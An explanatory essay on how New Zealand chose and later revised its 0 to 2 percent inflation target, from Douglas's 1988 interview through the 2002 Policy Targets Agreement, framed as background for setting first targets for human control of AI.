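# How New Zealand's two percent inflation target became a world standard, and what that implies for first targets for human control of AI

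## What an inflation target is and how it works

An inflation target is a publicly announced rate of price increase that a government sets for its central bank, or that the central bank sets for itself. In 1990, New Zealand became the first country to formally adopt one, with a range of 0 to 2 percent a year. Most rich countries now aim for 2 percent or close to it. *The Optimal Inflation Target* (Adam and Weber, 2024) lists targets of 2 percent for the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan, 3 percent for Brazil and 4 percent for India.

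### Prices and the index

Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices. Statisticians usually measure it with a consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the cost of a basket of things a typical household buys. New Zealand's basket holds about 700 goods and services, including apples, petrol, haircuts, university fees and rent, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Introduction to the Monetary Policy Handbook*. It leaves out company shares, which people buy as investments. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, applies its 2 percent target to a different index, the personal consumption expenditures price index, so the two countries' targets are not quite equivalent.

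At two percent inflation, a basket of goods that costs $100 today costs $102 next year and about $200 after 35 years. A fixed pension buys about a third less after 20 years. At 12 percent, a rate familiar to New Zealanders in the 1970s and 1980s, prices double in a little over six years, and the same basket costs about $5,300 after 35 years.

### What the central bank does

Many central banks say they aim for price stability, which does not specify a rate of inflation. Alan Greenspan, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, took it to mean that inflation plays no part in the spending decisions of households and businesses (Atlanta Fed, 2026). His definition describes the goal well enough, but people cannot use it to check whether a central bank did its job last year, as they can with a numerical target.

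Central banks influence prices indirectly, mainly through the policy rate, a very short-term interest rate that governs lending and borrowing between the central bank and commercial banks. When it goes up, commercial banks charge more for mortgages and business loans and pay more on deposits. Households then save more and borrow less, and firms put off investment. Businesses with fewer customers as a result hire fewer people and find it harder to raise prices. A higher rate also tends to raise the value of the currency, which makes imports cheaper. A cut has the opposite effects.

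In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's main economic model, a change in the policy rate takes up to two years to have its largest effect on inflation. The bank therefore has to set the rate based on its inflation forecast, and its instructions from the government refer to inflation "over the medium term", a period the government deliberately leaves undefined.

### Why it matters whether people believe the number

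In the usual account, inflation depends on both the pressure of demand and inflation expectations, which are the inflation that households, firms and investors expect and build into wages, prices and interest rates. A furniture maker who revises her prices once a year, and expects her costs and her rivals' prices to rise by 2 percent, will raise her own by about 2 percent, and her staff will settle for a similar pay rise. If everybody expects 10 percent instead, prices and wages will rise by about that much unless the central bank reduces demand enough to stop it.

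According to McDermott and Williams's *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (2018), an inflation target becomes easier to hit once firms and workers are convinced that policymakers will aim for it, because they are then more likely to set prices and wages in line with it, even after a shock. Economists call this belief the central bank's credibility. They call long-run inflation expectations anchored when they stay near the target even though current inflation does not. According to the Bank of Canada's *Our commitment to 2% inflation* (2023), firms tend to absorb day-to-day changes in their costs where the central bank has a credible record, but raise prices more often when inflation is high.

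When inflation rose recently in New Zealand, short-term expectations rose with it, but long-term expectations stayed anchored near the two percent target. Inflation peaked at 7.3 percent in 2022, and expectations for the year ahead climbed from 3.7 percent in late 2021 to just over 5 percent by the end of 2022, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's then governor (Orr, 2024, *The monetary policy remit and two percent inflation*). Yet in March 2023 the average forecast for inflation ten years ahead was 2.2 percent, according to the bank's *Supporting New Zealand's economic stability* (2023). That forecast comes from a survey of economists, forecasters and industry leaders, who presumably know the target better than most shoppers.

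Announcing an inflation target does not by itself make people believe it. Disinflation, a fall in the rate of inflation, usually reduces output and employment for a while, and a government facing an election has reason to give up halfway. Economists in the 1970s and 1980s made a more general argument that a government that has promised low inflation can briefly raise employment by breaking the promise. People expect this and set wages and prices accordingly, so the country ends up with higher inflation and little gain in employment. The favoured remedy was a central bank free from day-to-day political instruction. New Zealand combined that freedom with a Policy Targets Agreement, a public contract between the finance minister and the central bank governor that stated the target.

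### Ranges, midpoints and points

A target can be a single number, called a point target, like the Federal Reserve's 2 percent, or a range, like the 2 to 3 percent Australia has used. New Zealand and Canada combine the two. Their range is 1 to 3 percent, and their central banks aim for the midpoint, 2 percent.

A point target gives wage bargainers and investors one figure to plan around, but actual inflation will almost never equal it, and a central bank that seems to miss all the time may lose credibility. A target range is easier to hit and better reflects how loosely a central bank controls inflation, but people may think the bank is indifferent between 1.1 and 2.9 percent. Research on which is better is mixed. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand concluded in its 2023 review that the two designs differ little in flexibility as long as the bank aims for the middle of the range and has no fixed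 deadline.

New Zealand's original target was a range of 0 to 2 percent, so 2 percent was the ceiling and the midpoint was 1 percent.

### Interest rates and the lower bound

The interest rate that a bank advertises is a nominal rate. What a saver gains, or a borrower pays, in terms of things money can buy is the real rate. The two are linked by an identity:

nominal interest rate = real interest rate + expected inflation

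A deposit that pays 5 percent when people expect 3 percent inflation has a real return of 2 percent. Decisions to borrow, build and hire depend on the real rate, but the central bank sets a nominal one.

Nominal interest rates have a floor because banknotes pay no interest. If a bank charged its customers 3 percent a year to hold their deposits, many would withdraw their money in cash. Storing cash is inconvenient and costs money, so several central banks have been able to set rates below zero, but only slightly. Economists use the term "lower bound" for the level below which further cuts stop being useful. Technical problems can also create a lower bound. In early 2020, some New Zealand commercial banks had computer systems that were not ready for negative rates.

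The inflation target matters when the policy rate is at its floor, because the real rate then depends on expected inflation. With the policy rate at zero and expected inflation of 2 percent, the real rate is minus 2 percent, which strongly encourages people to borrow and spend. If people instead expect prices to fall by 2 percent a year, the real rate cannot go below plus 2 percent, however deep the recession. *Zero matters*, a Money and Banking blog post, gives this example.

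A central bank's room to cut interest rates also depends on the neutral real interest rate, the real rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Nobody can observe it, and estimates vary. If it is 1 percent and expected inflation is 2 percent, the policy rate in normal times is about 3 percent, so the central bank can cut by about 3 percentage points before it reaches zero. If expected inflation is zero, it can cut by only about 1 point. A fall in the neutral rate also reduces this room. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand estimates that its neutral nominal policy rate has fallen by more than 2 percentage points since 2008.

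### Why central banks do not aim for zero

If stable prices are the goal, zero looks like the natural target. Central banks usually give three reasons for aiming higher.

Measurement bias is the amount by which the official index overstates or understates the true rise in the cost of living. Most indices overstate it. When a new phone costs the same as last year's but takes better pictures, the buyer gets more for the money, and statisticians capture only part of that gain. Lebow and Rudd estimated in 2001 that the American CPI overstated inflation by about 0.6 percentage points a year. On that estimate, a measured rate of 0.6 percent would mean that the cost of living had not risen. This bias is a reason to aim slightly above zero, but it is far too small to justify a 2 percent target by itself.

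The lower bound on interest rates is a reason for a positive target because each extra point of expected inflation lets the central bank cut rates by one more point in a recession. A positive target also keeps some distance from deflation, a general fall in prices. Deflation increases the real burden of debt and can lead households to put off spending, just when the central bank is least able to help. The Bank of Canada gives this as its reason for not going below 2 percent.

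Downward wage rigidity is the reluctance of employers and workers to accept cuts in money wages. For example, a sawmill that has lost orders might be able to keep all its staff only if real wages fall by 2 percent. If inflation is 2 percent, it can freeze pay for a year, but if inflation is zero, it has to cut pay, and if the workers refuse, it lays some of them off. Economists say that a little inflation can "grease the wheels" of the labour market, a phrase the Cleveland Fed's *Why Does the Fed Care about Inflation?* also uses. The argument only works if people resent a cut in money wages more than an equal loss through higher prices.

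### What inflation costs

Against these stand the costs of inflation, many of which grow when it is very high or erratic.

Inflation makes prices less informative. Firms change their prices at different times, so when inflation is high, some goods look cheap only because their sellers haven't raised their prices yet. Buyers and investors then respond to price differences that don't reflect scarcity.

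Inflation also distorts taxes. New Zealand taxes nominal interest, including the part that only makes up for rising prices. A saver who earns a real return of 3 percent before tax and is taxed at 30 percent keeps 2.1 percent when there is no inflation. If inflation is 10 percent and her bank pays 13 percent, she pays 3.9 points in tax and keeps 9.1 percent, which is less than the rise in prices.

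Unexpected inflation moves wealth from lenders to borrowers, who repay in money that buys less, and it hurts anyone on a fixed income. When lenders expect inflation, they protect themselves by charging higher interest, which makes the first years of a mortgage harder to afford.

High inflation may also sustain itself, because people start to pay attention to it. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand cites an estimate that Americans do so when inflation reaches 3 to 4 percent. Above that level, people's expectations of future inflation drift from the target more easily, and the central bank has to raise interest rates by more to bring inflation back down.

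These considerations favour a low, positive target over zero or 10 percent. They do not show that 2 percent is best, and different economic models produce different best rates.

### An aim and a record

An inflation figure can be a descriptive baseline, which records what inflation is or has been, or a normative target, which states what somebody wants it to be. The two were far apart in New Zealand in the late 1980s. Annual inflation had run at around 10 to 15 percent since the early 1970s, and the aim was 0 to 2 percent. A target based on past inflation would have been about 12 percent, but this one was meant to bring inflation down. McDermott and Williams describe the first range as mainly a communications device, a way to convince the public that the drive against inflation would go on.

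A gap between actual inflation and the target therefore does not show that the target is wrong, though a long one can weaken the target's credibility. When the Atlanta Fed reviewed the figures in April 2026, American inflation had been above 2 percent since 2021, and the Federal Reserve still aimed for 2 percent. In the same month, New Zealand's rate was 3.1 percent, just outside its unchanged target range, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary policy* page.

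New Zealand's economists began by wondering what would happen if they told everyone that inflation should be about 2 percent and then aimed for it. How such a loosely chosen number became so hard to change matters for the first human-control targets for AI, because those may also be rough guesses that people then build on. A human-control target is a stated level of human decision-making, review or power to stop AI systems that a government or organisation commits to keeping.

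## New Zealand, 1984 to 1990: how the range of 0 to 2 percent was chosen

Before 1984, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand advised the finance minister, who made the decisions. The law required the bank to "give effect to the monetary policy of the Government", as McDermott and Williams point out, and listed production, trade and full employment as goals alongside stable prices. Don Brash, who became governor in September 1988, said in a Reserve Bank speech that policy in those years followed a cycle that "looked suspiciously like the three-yearly election cycle".

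The best-known case is from 1981. According to *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* (Brash 2013), the bank warned in private all year that inflationary pressure was building, and asked for permission to tighten policy. Robert Muldoon, who was both prime minister and finance minister, faced an election and ignored the advice. He won narrowly, and in 1982 he froze prices, wages, dividends and rents. The freeze held inflation down for a time, but inflationary pressure kept growing. Brash had himself stood for Muldoon's party in that election, so this account does not come from an old political opponent.

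Labour won the election of July 1984, and Roger Douglas became finance minister. By March 1985 the government had floated the New Zealand dollar and committed to borrowing from private investors to cover its deficits. These decisions gave the Reserve Bank control over how much money it created. A central bank that defends a fixed exchange rate has to issue local money whenever it buys foreign currency, and one that lends to the government issues money whenever the government overspends. Douglas also told the bank to reduce inflation and stopped taking part in its daily decisions, although the law still allowed him to.

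Progress was hard to see at first. Wages and prices jumped when the freeze ended, and in late 1986 the government introduced a 10 percent tax on nearly all goods and services. In the year to June 1987 consumer prices rose 18.9 percent. According to *Inflation targeting 14 years on* (Brash, 2002), the tax alone added about 8 percent to the price level. At one point the interest rate on ninety-day bank bills passed 25 percent, and much of the public thought the fight against inflation had failed.

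### Looking for something to hold the bank to

In mid-1986 Douglas asked his officials how to make monetary policy harder for politicians to manipulate, and they recommended a more independent central bank. The government then needed a way to hold such a bank to account. It already had a general approach to accountability, because it was reorganising the whole public sector around contracts between ministers and the heads of agencies. Each contract listed the products or services the agency had to deliver, called outputs, and let the agency's head decide how to deliver them.

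A central bank's output is harder to specify than that of a passport office, which can promise a number of passports. According to *Inflation targeting* (Sherwin, 1999), an address by a senior Reserve Bank official, some people proposed using a measure of the monetary base, which is roughly cash plus the money that commercial banks keep at the central bank. The bank could control this fairly directly, but officials could not find a stable relationship between the monetary base and prices, so a governor could have supplied exactly the agreed amount of money and still left the country with 10 percent inflation.

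The United States, Britain and West Germany had all announced targets for money supply growth, on the theory that prices would follow. Central banks often missed these targets, or hit them without getting the inflation they wanted, according to Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025). New Zealand's own money supply had swung wildly since the government deregulated finance. David Archer, a former assistant governor, said that officials settled on inflation targets "as the least bad of the alternatives available".

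The bank's economists had not been thinking about inflation numbers for long. In March 1987 Brian Silverstone, an economist on study leave at the bank, and his colleague Eric Hansen sent a questionnaire to about 25 of them. *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (Silverstone, 2014) reports twelve replies to the question of whether the bank should have an explicit path for the inflation it wanted, either for internal use only or for the public as well. Seven were in favour and five against.

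Silverstone also quotes Michael Reddell, who ran the monetary policy section of the bank's economics department at the time of the first target. Reddell recalled that he and his colleagues spent a lot of time analysing the monetary base and very little on inflation itself. A book on financial policy that the bank published in 1986 mentions the exchange rate ten times as often as inflation. An article in the bank's *Bulletin* in June 1987 said that policymakers generally had no specific inflation rate in mind, at least in the short term.

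### The interview of 1 April 1988

By early 1988 inflation had fallen to about 9 percent, the first time it had been below 10 percent in some 15 years, except during the freeze. Businesses expected it to average 6.7 percent over the next two years, according to Works in Progress. Douglas worried that people would think the campaign against inflation was over, and that their expectations would settle at 5 to 7 percent. If employers and unions wrote 6 percent into their wage agreements, reducing inflation further would put more people out of work, so he wanted expectations to fall first.

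In late March he told his advisers that the government had to show it meant to go further. They left the meeting unsure how seriously to take him. The next day, 1 April, he said in a television interview that policy would aim to bring inflation down to "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent" over the next couple of years. According to Sherwin, he had not consulted officials or, apparently, his parliamentary colleagues, and the Reserve Bank was as surprised as everyone else.

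The meeting the day before the interview, and several similar comments that Douglas made in the following days, suggest that he had planned the message and perhaps improvised the figure. Brash told Quartz that the interviewer had asked whether the government was satisfied now that inflation was below 10 percent, and that Douglas's answer was entirely off the cuff, but Brash did not join the bank until five months after the interview.

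The fear behind it was real at the time. On 14 April, when statisticians announced an annual rate of 9 percent, Douglas spoke of a "psychological barrier" to getting below 5 or 6 percent, and said that momentum would be lost if people thought that was good enough. *Inflation not low enough -Douglas* (Burns, 1988) reported this on the front page of *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, but did not mention his goal of 0 to 1 percent. Two weeks after the broadcast, the newspaper evidently considered the warning more newsworthy than the goal.

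Few people believed either. That month a newspaper cartoonist mocked the Reserve Bank for predicting inflation below 4 percent within two years, and Douglas had asked for a much lower rate than that.

### From 0 to 1 to 0 to 2

Douglas backed away from his timetable, but asked the Reserve Bank and the Treasury to work out public inflation goals for the next few years that would be consistent with what he had said. Within weeks they arrived at 0 to 2 percent. The bank's *Bulletin* for June 1988, quoted by McDermott and Williams, describes the goal as price stability by the 1990s, and explains that this probably meant measured inflation "in the order of 0–2 per cent" because of problems with how the price index was constructed.

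Those problems were the measurement bias described earlier. Officials estimated that New Zealand's index overstated inflation by about 0.75 percentage points a year and rounded this up to 1. "It wasn't ruthlessly scientific," Reddell told Quartz. He has also said the range was settled "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off".

Accounts differ on how the bank then arrived at 0 to 2 percent. In the Works in Progress account, the bank added a point to the top of Douglas's range of 0 to 1 percent. In Brash's 2013 account, it started from a true inflation rate of zero, which would show up as 1 percent in the index, and allowed a point on either side because monetary policy is imprecise. If the index overstates inflation by 1 point, Douglas's range should have moved up at both ends, to 1 to 2 percent, but the first account gives no reason for leaving the floor at 0. Brash's account explains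 the floor, but it implies that the bank would accept a true fall in prices of 1 percent a year as readily as a true rise of 1 percent.

The first version fits the order of events better, since Douglas's figure came first and officials were trying to stay close to it. Brash's version is neater, and may have been partly tidied up later. Sherwin (2000), in *Strategic Choices in Inflation Targeting*, gives a vaguer account that is probably closer to the truth than either. He describes a general ambition to get close to true price stability, and a "loose presumption" that the bias might be about 1 point.

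The participants also disagree about who did what, and when. Quartz, following Brash, places the work on bias after Brash's arrival in September 1988. The June *Bulletin* shows that at least the basic allowance came earlier, and Brash himself wrote in 2013 that everyone clearly understood the task as 0 to 2 percent by the day he started. In a speech in 2000, on the Reserve Bank of New Zealand website, he credited Douglas with making it clear to the bank in early April 1988 that it should get inflation down to 0 to 2 percent. Douglas remembers it in much the same way. "I just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck," he told a reporter whose story ran in The Japan Times (2023). But in their longer accounts, both Sherwin and Brash report that he said "0 to 1" on television, and Sherwin writes that officials advised on the change over the next few weeks. Douglas may well have approved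 0 to 2 at some point that April, but he does not seem to have announced it on 1 April.

Brash once said of these events that "history can be surprisingly confusing, even for those who were there", and the evidence for the bias is a further source of confusion. In *Inflation targeting three decades on* (2017), he writes that "to the extent we had a rationale" it was an assumed upward bias in measured inflation, which he says the Boskin committee in the United States had judged to be 1 percent a year. The Boskin commission, a panel of economists appointed by the US Senate, studied the American index and reported in December 1996, more than eight years after the choice. Brash may only have meant that later research supported the guess, which it did to some extent, but a reader could easily conclude that the bank had relied on the research. His word for the bias in 2013, "assumed", is more accurate.

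### The number gets a deadline and a contract

Douglas left office before his policy became law. He fell out with the prime minister, David Lange, and had to resign at the end of 1988, according to the New Zealand Herald. David Caygill succeeded him.

In mid-1989, Brash wrote in a draft of the bank's annual report that he was confident of getting inflation below 2 percent by the year to March 1993. The minister asked whether the end of 1992 might be feasible, because he liked the sound of "0 to 2 by '92". Brash agreed, and he and his colleagues repeated the phrase endlessly from then on. The target appeared in the annual report and in Caygill's 1989 Budget, where, in Sherwin's view, it was first strictly defined.

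Meanwhile, officials were arguing about the new law. The Reserve Bank wanted Parliament to require price stability and leave the bank's board to deliver it. The Treasury thought elected politicians should keep some control over officials with so much power. Under the compromise, the government and the governor would agree on a goal, and the governor alone would decide how to reach it.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act, which Parliament passed in December 1989, gave monetary policy a single function, to "achieve and maintain stability in the general level of prices". The finance minister and each new governor had to decide what rate of inflation counted as stability and state it in a written public agreement. The government could override the agreement, but only in public. The governor had to publish a full explanation of policy at least every six months, and could lose the job for "inadequate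 performance".

Ten of the 23 submissions to the parliamentary committee raised concerns about the single function, and some members of both main parties had serious doubts. The bill still passed without a dissenting vote, though Sherwin mentions that Muldoon was in hospital at the time.

The Act would have allowed a target for the exchange rate, for national income in money terms, or conceivably for the money supply. But by then, Brash said in 2002, everybody understood that the agreement would use the inflation target announced more than 18 months earlier. Officials needed a measurable goal for the governor's contract, and they already had one from Douglas's campaign to lower inflation expectations.

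The timing also changed the contract. Officials had first imagined an employment contract that stated the inflation goal and got no more publicity than any other chief executive's. Once the government had a well-known number to defend, the contract became the Policy Targets Agreement. According to a Reserve Bank speech reprinted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2000), inflation targeting in New Zealand owed more to "the Harvard Business School" than to the monetarists of Chicago.

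A number that works well for persuasion can be a poor test of performance. A minister who announces an ambitious inflation figure and misses it faces brief embarrassment and can blame the price of oil. If the figure is in somebody's contract, a miss counts against that person even when oil prices caused it. Reserve Bank officials saw this difficulty. Inflation responds slowly to interest rates and also moves for reasons the bank cannot control, so they worried that the public would have less to judge the bank by than under a money target, and would have to trust that it was competent. The regular published statements were partly meant to address this worry.

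According to Sherwin, a committee of the bank's outside directors could recommend dismissing the governor if it concluded that the governor was not diligently striving to meet the target. This test was softer than automatic dismissal for missing the target, because it considered conduct as well as results. But the threat was deliberately directed at the governor personally. When Brash asked why the agreement was with the governor and not with the bank, the minister answered that the government could not fire the whole bank, "but we sure as hell can fire the governor".

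Sherwin says the idea of the range as a hard limit emerged afterwards, partly from the bank's own publicity, which stressed Brash's personal accountability. In *"12 Angry Men" and the Reserve Bank*, a post on his blog Croaking Cassandra, Reddell says he thinks the bank now exaggerates how rigid it was then, and that its practice was looser than its rhetoric. The two recollections are compatible, since a bank can publicly describe a limit as strict while using plenty of judgement in private.

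### What the first agreement said

Brash and Caygill signed the first Policy Targets Agreement on 2 March 1990. The agreement, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), required price stability by the year ending December 1992. It stated that annual inflation of 0 to 2 percent "will be taken to represent the achievement of price stability". The bank then had to keep inflation in that range until Brash's term ended in August 1993.

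Inflation at the time was a little over 5 percent according to Sherwin, and 7.6 percent according to Inquirer Business. Most of the difference probably comes from the sales tax, which the government had raised again in July 1989, from 10 to 12.5 percent. To bring inflation down to the 0 to 2 percent range in steps, the bank added its own interim targets of 3 to 5 percent for 1990 and 1.5 to 3.5 percent for 1991.

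Much of the agreement is about problems with the index it used to measure inflation. New Zealand's consumer price index included house prices and the cost of mortgages, which was unusual among rich countries. When the bank raised interest rates to bring inflation down, mortgages became more expensive and the index went up. The two men kept the index anyway, "for practical purposes", but the bank had to publish a second one that used estimated rents instead. If the two measures differed by half a percentage point or more in 1992 or 1993, the governor could ask for new targets.

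Other events could reopen the agreement, including a change in sales tax, a large move in export or import prices, a natural disaster, or a disease that killed a lot of livestock. Wage rises and wider profit margins could not reopen it, and the agreement explicitly ruled out accommodating them. This reflects Douglas's original aim of changing the expectations of unions and employers.

### How arbitrary was it?

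The Australian economist John Quiggin writes in *Low inflation targeting is such a dubious idea* (2024) that New Zealand picked the range "without any theoretical basis", as the lowest that its central bank could plausibly pursue.

The point about plausibility is doubtful. Brash recalls many of his colleagues expecting to reach about 5 percent fairly easily, but thinking that getting below 2 percent would be nearly impossible. Reddell told Inquirer Business that there were "some pretty vicious internal debates" and that not everyone agreed the bank should aim so low. If officials had wanted a number that looked achievable, they would have picked a higher one.

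At least one part of the choice, aiming near zero, had a theoretical basis, whether or not the theory was right. The government wanted stable prices, and most economists had stopped believing that higher inflation could produce lasting growth. New Zealand's own record seemed to confirm this, since the country had had some of the highest inflation in the rich world and some of the slowest growth. The idea was also old. In 1931 Otto Niemeyer, the Bank of England official who advised New Zealand on founding a central bank, proposed that the new bank's primary duty be to keep the value of its notes stable, in wording he borrowed from the statutes of the Bank of Estonia.

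Allowing for measurement bias was reasonable too, since a measured rate of zero would probably have meant falling prices. The size of the allowance was a rough estimate, and it was rounded up for convenience. Without the rounding, the ceiling would have been 1.75 percent under either version of the arithmetic. That figure is no less defensible than 2 percent, though much harder to promote to the public.

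The width of the range has the weakest support. Brash explains it by the imprecision of monetary policy, but nobody at the bank knew how imprecise policy was. He admitted in 2002 that they began with "no evidence at all" of how far a change in interest rates would move inflation in New Zealand. Sherwin reports simulations that the bank ran about ten years after it began. Inflation stayed within a range two points wide about 50 percent of the time under the gentlest policy the bank tried, and 75 percent under the most aggressive. A governor doing the job properly could therefore expect to miss the range fairly often, even though missing it could get him fired.

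The deadline is the purest case of arbitrariness. The minister brought it forward by three months because it rhymed.

Quiggin is also right that officials did not weigh the costs and benefits of different targets. None of the participants describes comparing 0 to 2 percent with, say, 3 to 5 percent. They also do not mention the two main arguments for a higher target, the lower bound on interest rates and downward wage rigidity, in explaining the choice. Brash raised both in 2017, but as reasons to wonder whether 2 percent is too low today. The lower bound can hardly have seemed urgent in 1988, when New Zealand's short-term interest rates had recently been above 25 percent.

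The exact edges of the range mattered little for Douglas's purpose. With inflation at 9 percent and expectations near 7, wage bargainers would have concluded from a ceiling of 1.75, 2 or even 2.5 percent that the government would not settle for 5 percent. The edges became important once they were in a contract and inflation was close enough to cross them, and by then they looked much more carefully chosen than they had been.

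The 2 percent figure that later became famous was also only the top of the range. The 1990 agreement does not mention a midpoint, but according to Brash the centre was 1 percent, which was also the closest to true price stability. Germany's central bank had used 2 percent as a planning assumption in the 1980s. In New Zealand it was the most inflation the governor could allow, so keeping inflation at exactly 2 percent would have left no room for a bad harvest to push it higher.

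## New Zealand, 1990 to 2026: meeting the target and changing it

New Zealand reached its inflation target a year before the original deadline. Annual inflation was 1 percent in December 1991, and the first Policy Targets Agreement had allowed until December 1992. Governments and governors changed the target three times between 1996 and 2012, moving it from a range centred on 1 percent to one centred on 2 percent, by then the usual target elsewhere.

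### Reaching the target early

The National Party won the election of October 1990, and the new government thought that lowering inflation so quickly was reducing output and employment too much. In December, within a year of the first agreement, it signed a second one with Brash that moved the deadline to the end of 1993. Both main parties had supported the range of 0 to 2 percent before the election, but according to *Part IV. New Zealand* (1997), a history of the policy in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York journal, people in the financial sector were calling it a dangerous "obsession".

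The extra year made no visible difference. On the bank's revised path, inflation would still be between 2.5 and 4.5 percent in December 1991. It was actually 1 percent, or 1.7 percent on the bank's measure of underlying inflation, which left out certain shocks. The bank had undershot its interim target by at least 0.8 percentage points, which it explained by saying that the economy had shrunk more than it expected. In September 1991 it had begun to ease policy sharply because it feared that inflation would fall below the next year's range. The interest rate on ninety-day bank bills fell from 14.6 percent in August 1990 to 8.8 percent by the end of 1991.

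Unemployment meanwhile rose to about 11 percent. Nobody can say how much of that increase the target caused. Underlying inflation had already fallen from almost 17 percent in early 1985 to about 5 percent by the time Brash signed the first agreement, and some of that fall came before Douglas announced any number. In the same years the government was opening protected industries to imports, reorganising the public sector and changing how employers and workers set wages. Several of New Zealand's main export markets were in recession in 1991.

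The target's effect on unemployment is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without a published number. The government would probably still have tried to reduce inflation, and that would have put people out of work too. Douglas had hoped that the number would limit job losses by lowering expectations of inflation in advance. If he was right, unemployment would have been higher without it. Inflation also fell well below the path the bank had set, so some of the job losses came from policy that was tighter than the target required.

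### Life inside a narrow band

Keeping inflation between 0 and 2 percent was harder than getting it there. The bank officially aimed for 1 percent, but inflation was often near the top of the range, and the public came to think of 2 percent as the target.

The agreement's list of exempt shocks gave the bank some protection. The bank subtracted the direct effects of these shocks from the official index to get underlying inflation, and the government judged the bank on that figure. Some adjustments were mechanical, but others needed judgement because the bank itself decided whether a shock was "significant". For taxes and charges, it used a threshold of a quarter of a percentage point over a year. It left out oil prices in 1990–91 and 1994, and timber prices in 1993–94.

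The bank in effect judged its own performance, because it calculated underlying inflation itself. In the second quarter of 1995, the official index showed inflation of 4.6 percent, while underlying inflation was 2.2 percent. Much of the gap was mortgage interest, which the bank had good reason to exclude, but a sceptic had to take the bank's word for the other adjustments. McDermott and Williams write that officials found it increasingly difficult to decide which adjustments to make, and knew they could be accused of manipulating the result, although they "never received much" criticism of that kind.

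Even the more favorable measure of inflation was above 2 percent in both 1995 and 1996. Brash took "full responsibility" for the first breach, called it temporary and stayed in his job with the backing of the finance minister, Bill Birch. In April 1996, before the second breach had fully shown up in the figures, the bank's board wrote to Birch and recommended keeping the governor. Despite the threat of dismissal, Brash only had to explain himself, which was sensible for a miss of 0.2 percentage points that bad weather and vegetable prices had helped to cause.

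The narrow band also affected interest rates and the exchange rate. A stronger currency lowers prices sooner than weaker spending does, so a bank that has to correct inflation within about a year will rely on the exchange rate. In 1994 and 1995 the pressure came from a building boom, and construction costs in Auckland rose 11.8 percent in a year. A stronger dollar does little to lower carpenters' wages, so other prices had to rise less or fall to keep the average within range. The stronger dollar also reduced what exporters earned from sales abroad, though they had nothing to do with the boom.

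Ninety-day interest rates rose from 5.5 percent in June 1994 to 9.5 percent in December. After the October 1996 election, the New Zealand dollar reached an eight-year high against the US dollar and the yen. Brash had told a journalist a year earlier that there was no "room for being wrong at a rate of 1.8 to 1.9 percent".

The band was only partly to blame. McDermott and Williams concede that the bank was slow to notice how fast the economy was accelerating in 1992 and 1993, and a central bank that starts raising interest rates late usually has to raise them more steeply. In 1997, after the band had been widened, the bank began to set policy using an index that combined the exchange rate with short-term interest rates. This made interest rates more volatile than they needed to be and probably deepened the recession that followed the Asian financial crisis. The bank dropped the index in March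 1999.

### 1996: a higher ceiling

By mid-1996 the target was an election issue. New Zealand First, a populist party, wanted the bank to pursue growth and employment as well as stable prices. Labour proposed a range of minus 1 to 3 percent, and some private economists also favoured a wider range. Brash was unenthusiastic because he thought a wider range might raise inflation expectations and make the bank slower to react.

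The election left New Zealand First holding the balance of power, and on 10 December it formed a coalition with National. The coalition's first substantive announcement was a new target of 0 to 3 percent, and Brash signed the agreement the same day. He had not asked for the change, but later said that 0 to 2 percent had perhaps been too narrow for a small economy exposed to the weather and overseas markets.

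The argument had been mostly about the width of the target range, but widening it also raised the midpoint. Labour's version would have doubled the width and kept the midpoint at 1 percent, which would have put the floor below zero. Brash objected that no central bank would be comfortable with falling prices, so the floor stayed at zero and only the ceiling rose. A week later he told reporters that the bank's aim had moved from 1 percent to 1.5 percent.

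McDermott and Williams, researchers at the bank, report that long-term inflation expectations rose after this change, but not by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence either way, because the surveys they used begin in 1996 and include less than a year of answers from before the change.

### 2002: a higher floor

The next government, a coalition of Labour and the Alliance party, kept the range unchanged in 1999, although its finance minister, Michael Cullen, had campaigned in opposition for a range of minus 1 to 3 percent. It added an instruction to avoid "unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate". Cullen also commissioned an outside review from the Swedish economist Lars Svensson, who found that the bank's policy matched the best international practice.

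In April 2002 Brash resigned without warning to stand for Parliament for the National Party. This gave the government a chance to choose both a new governor and a new target. Michael Reddell, then one of three managers reporting directly to the governor, recounts the events in Croaking Cassandra's *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* and gives "politics" as his short explanation for the change in target.

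In his account, ministers were uneasy about New Zealand's slow growth and suspected that the bank raised interest rates at the first sign of inflation. The bank's forecasts in May 2002 assumed that rates would rise another 1.5 percentage points to bring inflation back to around the middle of the range. Yet inflation had been above the midpoint for almost the whole period since 1990, and its underlying rate had never been between 0 and 1 percent. Ministers could reasonably ask why the country should accept large rate increases to reach a midpoint where inflation had never stayed for long.

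The prime minister, Helen Clark, favoured Australia's target, which centred on 2.5 percent. Alan Bollard, the head of the Treasury and the government's choice for governor, resisted. The bank's staff had advised that 2.5 percent could not really count as the price stability the law required. Bollard agreed to raise the bottom of the range, making it 1 to 3 percent with a midpoint of 2. According to Reddell, Bollard wanted the target to reflect roughly what inflation had been in recent years and did not mean to raise inflation.

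The public argument was that a low target and aggressive policy had held back growth. According to McDermott and Williams, the bank's officials had found no clear evidence that average inflation of 2 percent would be better or worse for growth than 1.5 percent. This finding left the choice to politics, but it does not show that the choice was wrong.

A week before the signing, Brash (2002) warned in *Don't change the Policy Targets Agreement* that a higher midpoint could raise inflation expectations and interest rates, and would stretch the meaning of price stability. He was by then an opposition politician, but his prediction about expectations was specific enough to check.

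Bollard and Cullen signed the new agreement on 17 September. Its text, reproduced in Scoop's *Policy Targets Agreement*, required the bank to keep inflation in the range "on average over the medium term". The text now listed the previously exempt shocks as examples of events that might temporarily raise or lower inflation. When inflation left the range, the bank had to explain why and say what it was doing about it. Reddell doubts that the new wording changed much, because the bank had always looked at its medium-term forecasts.

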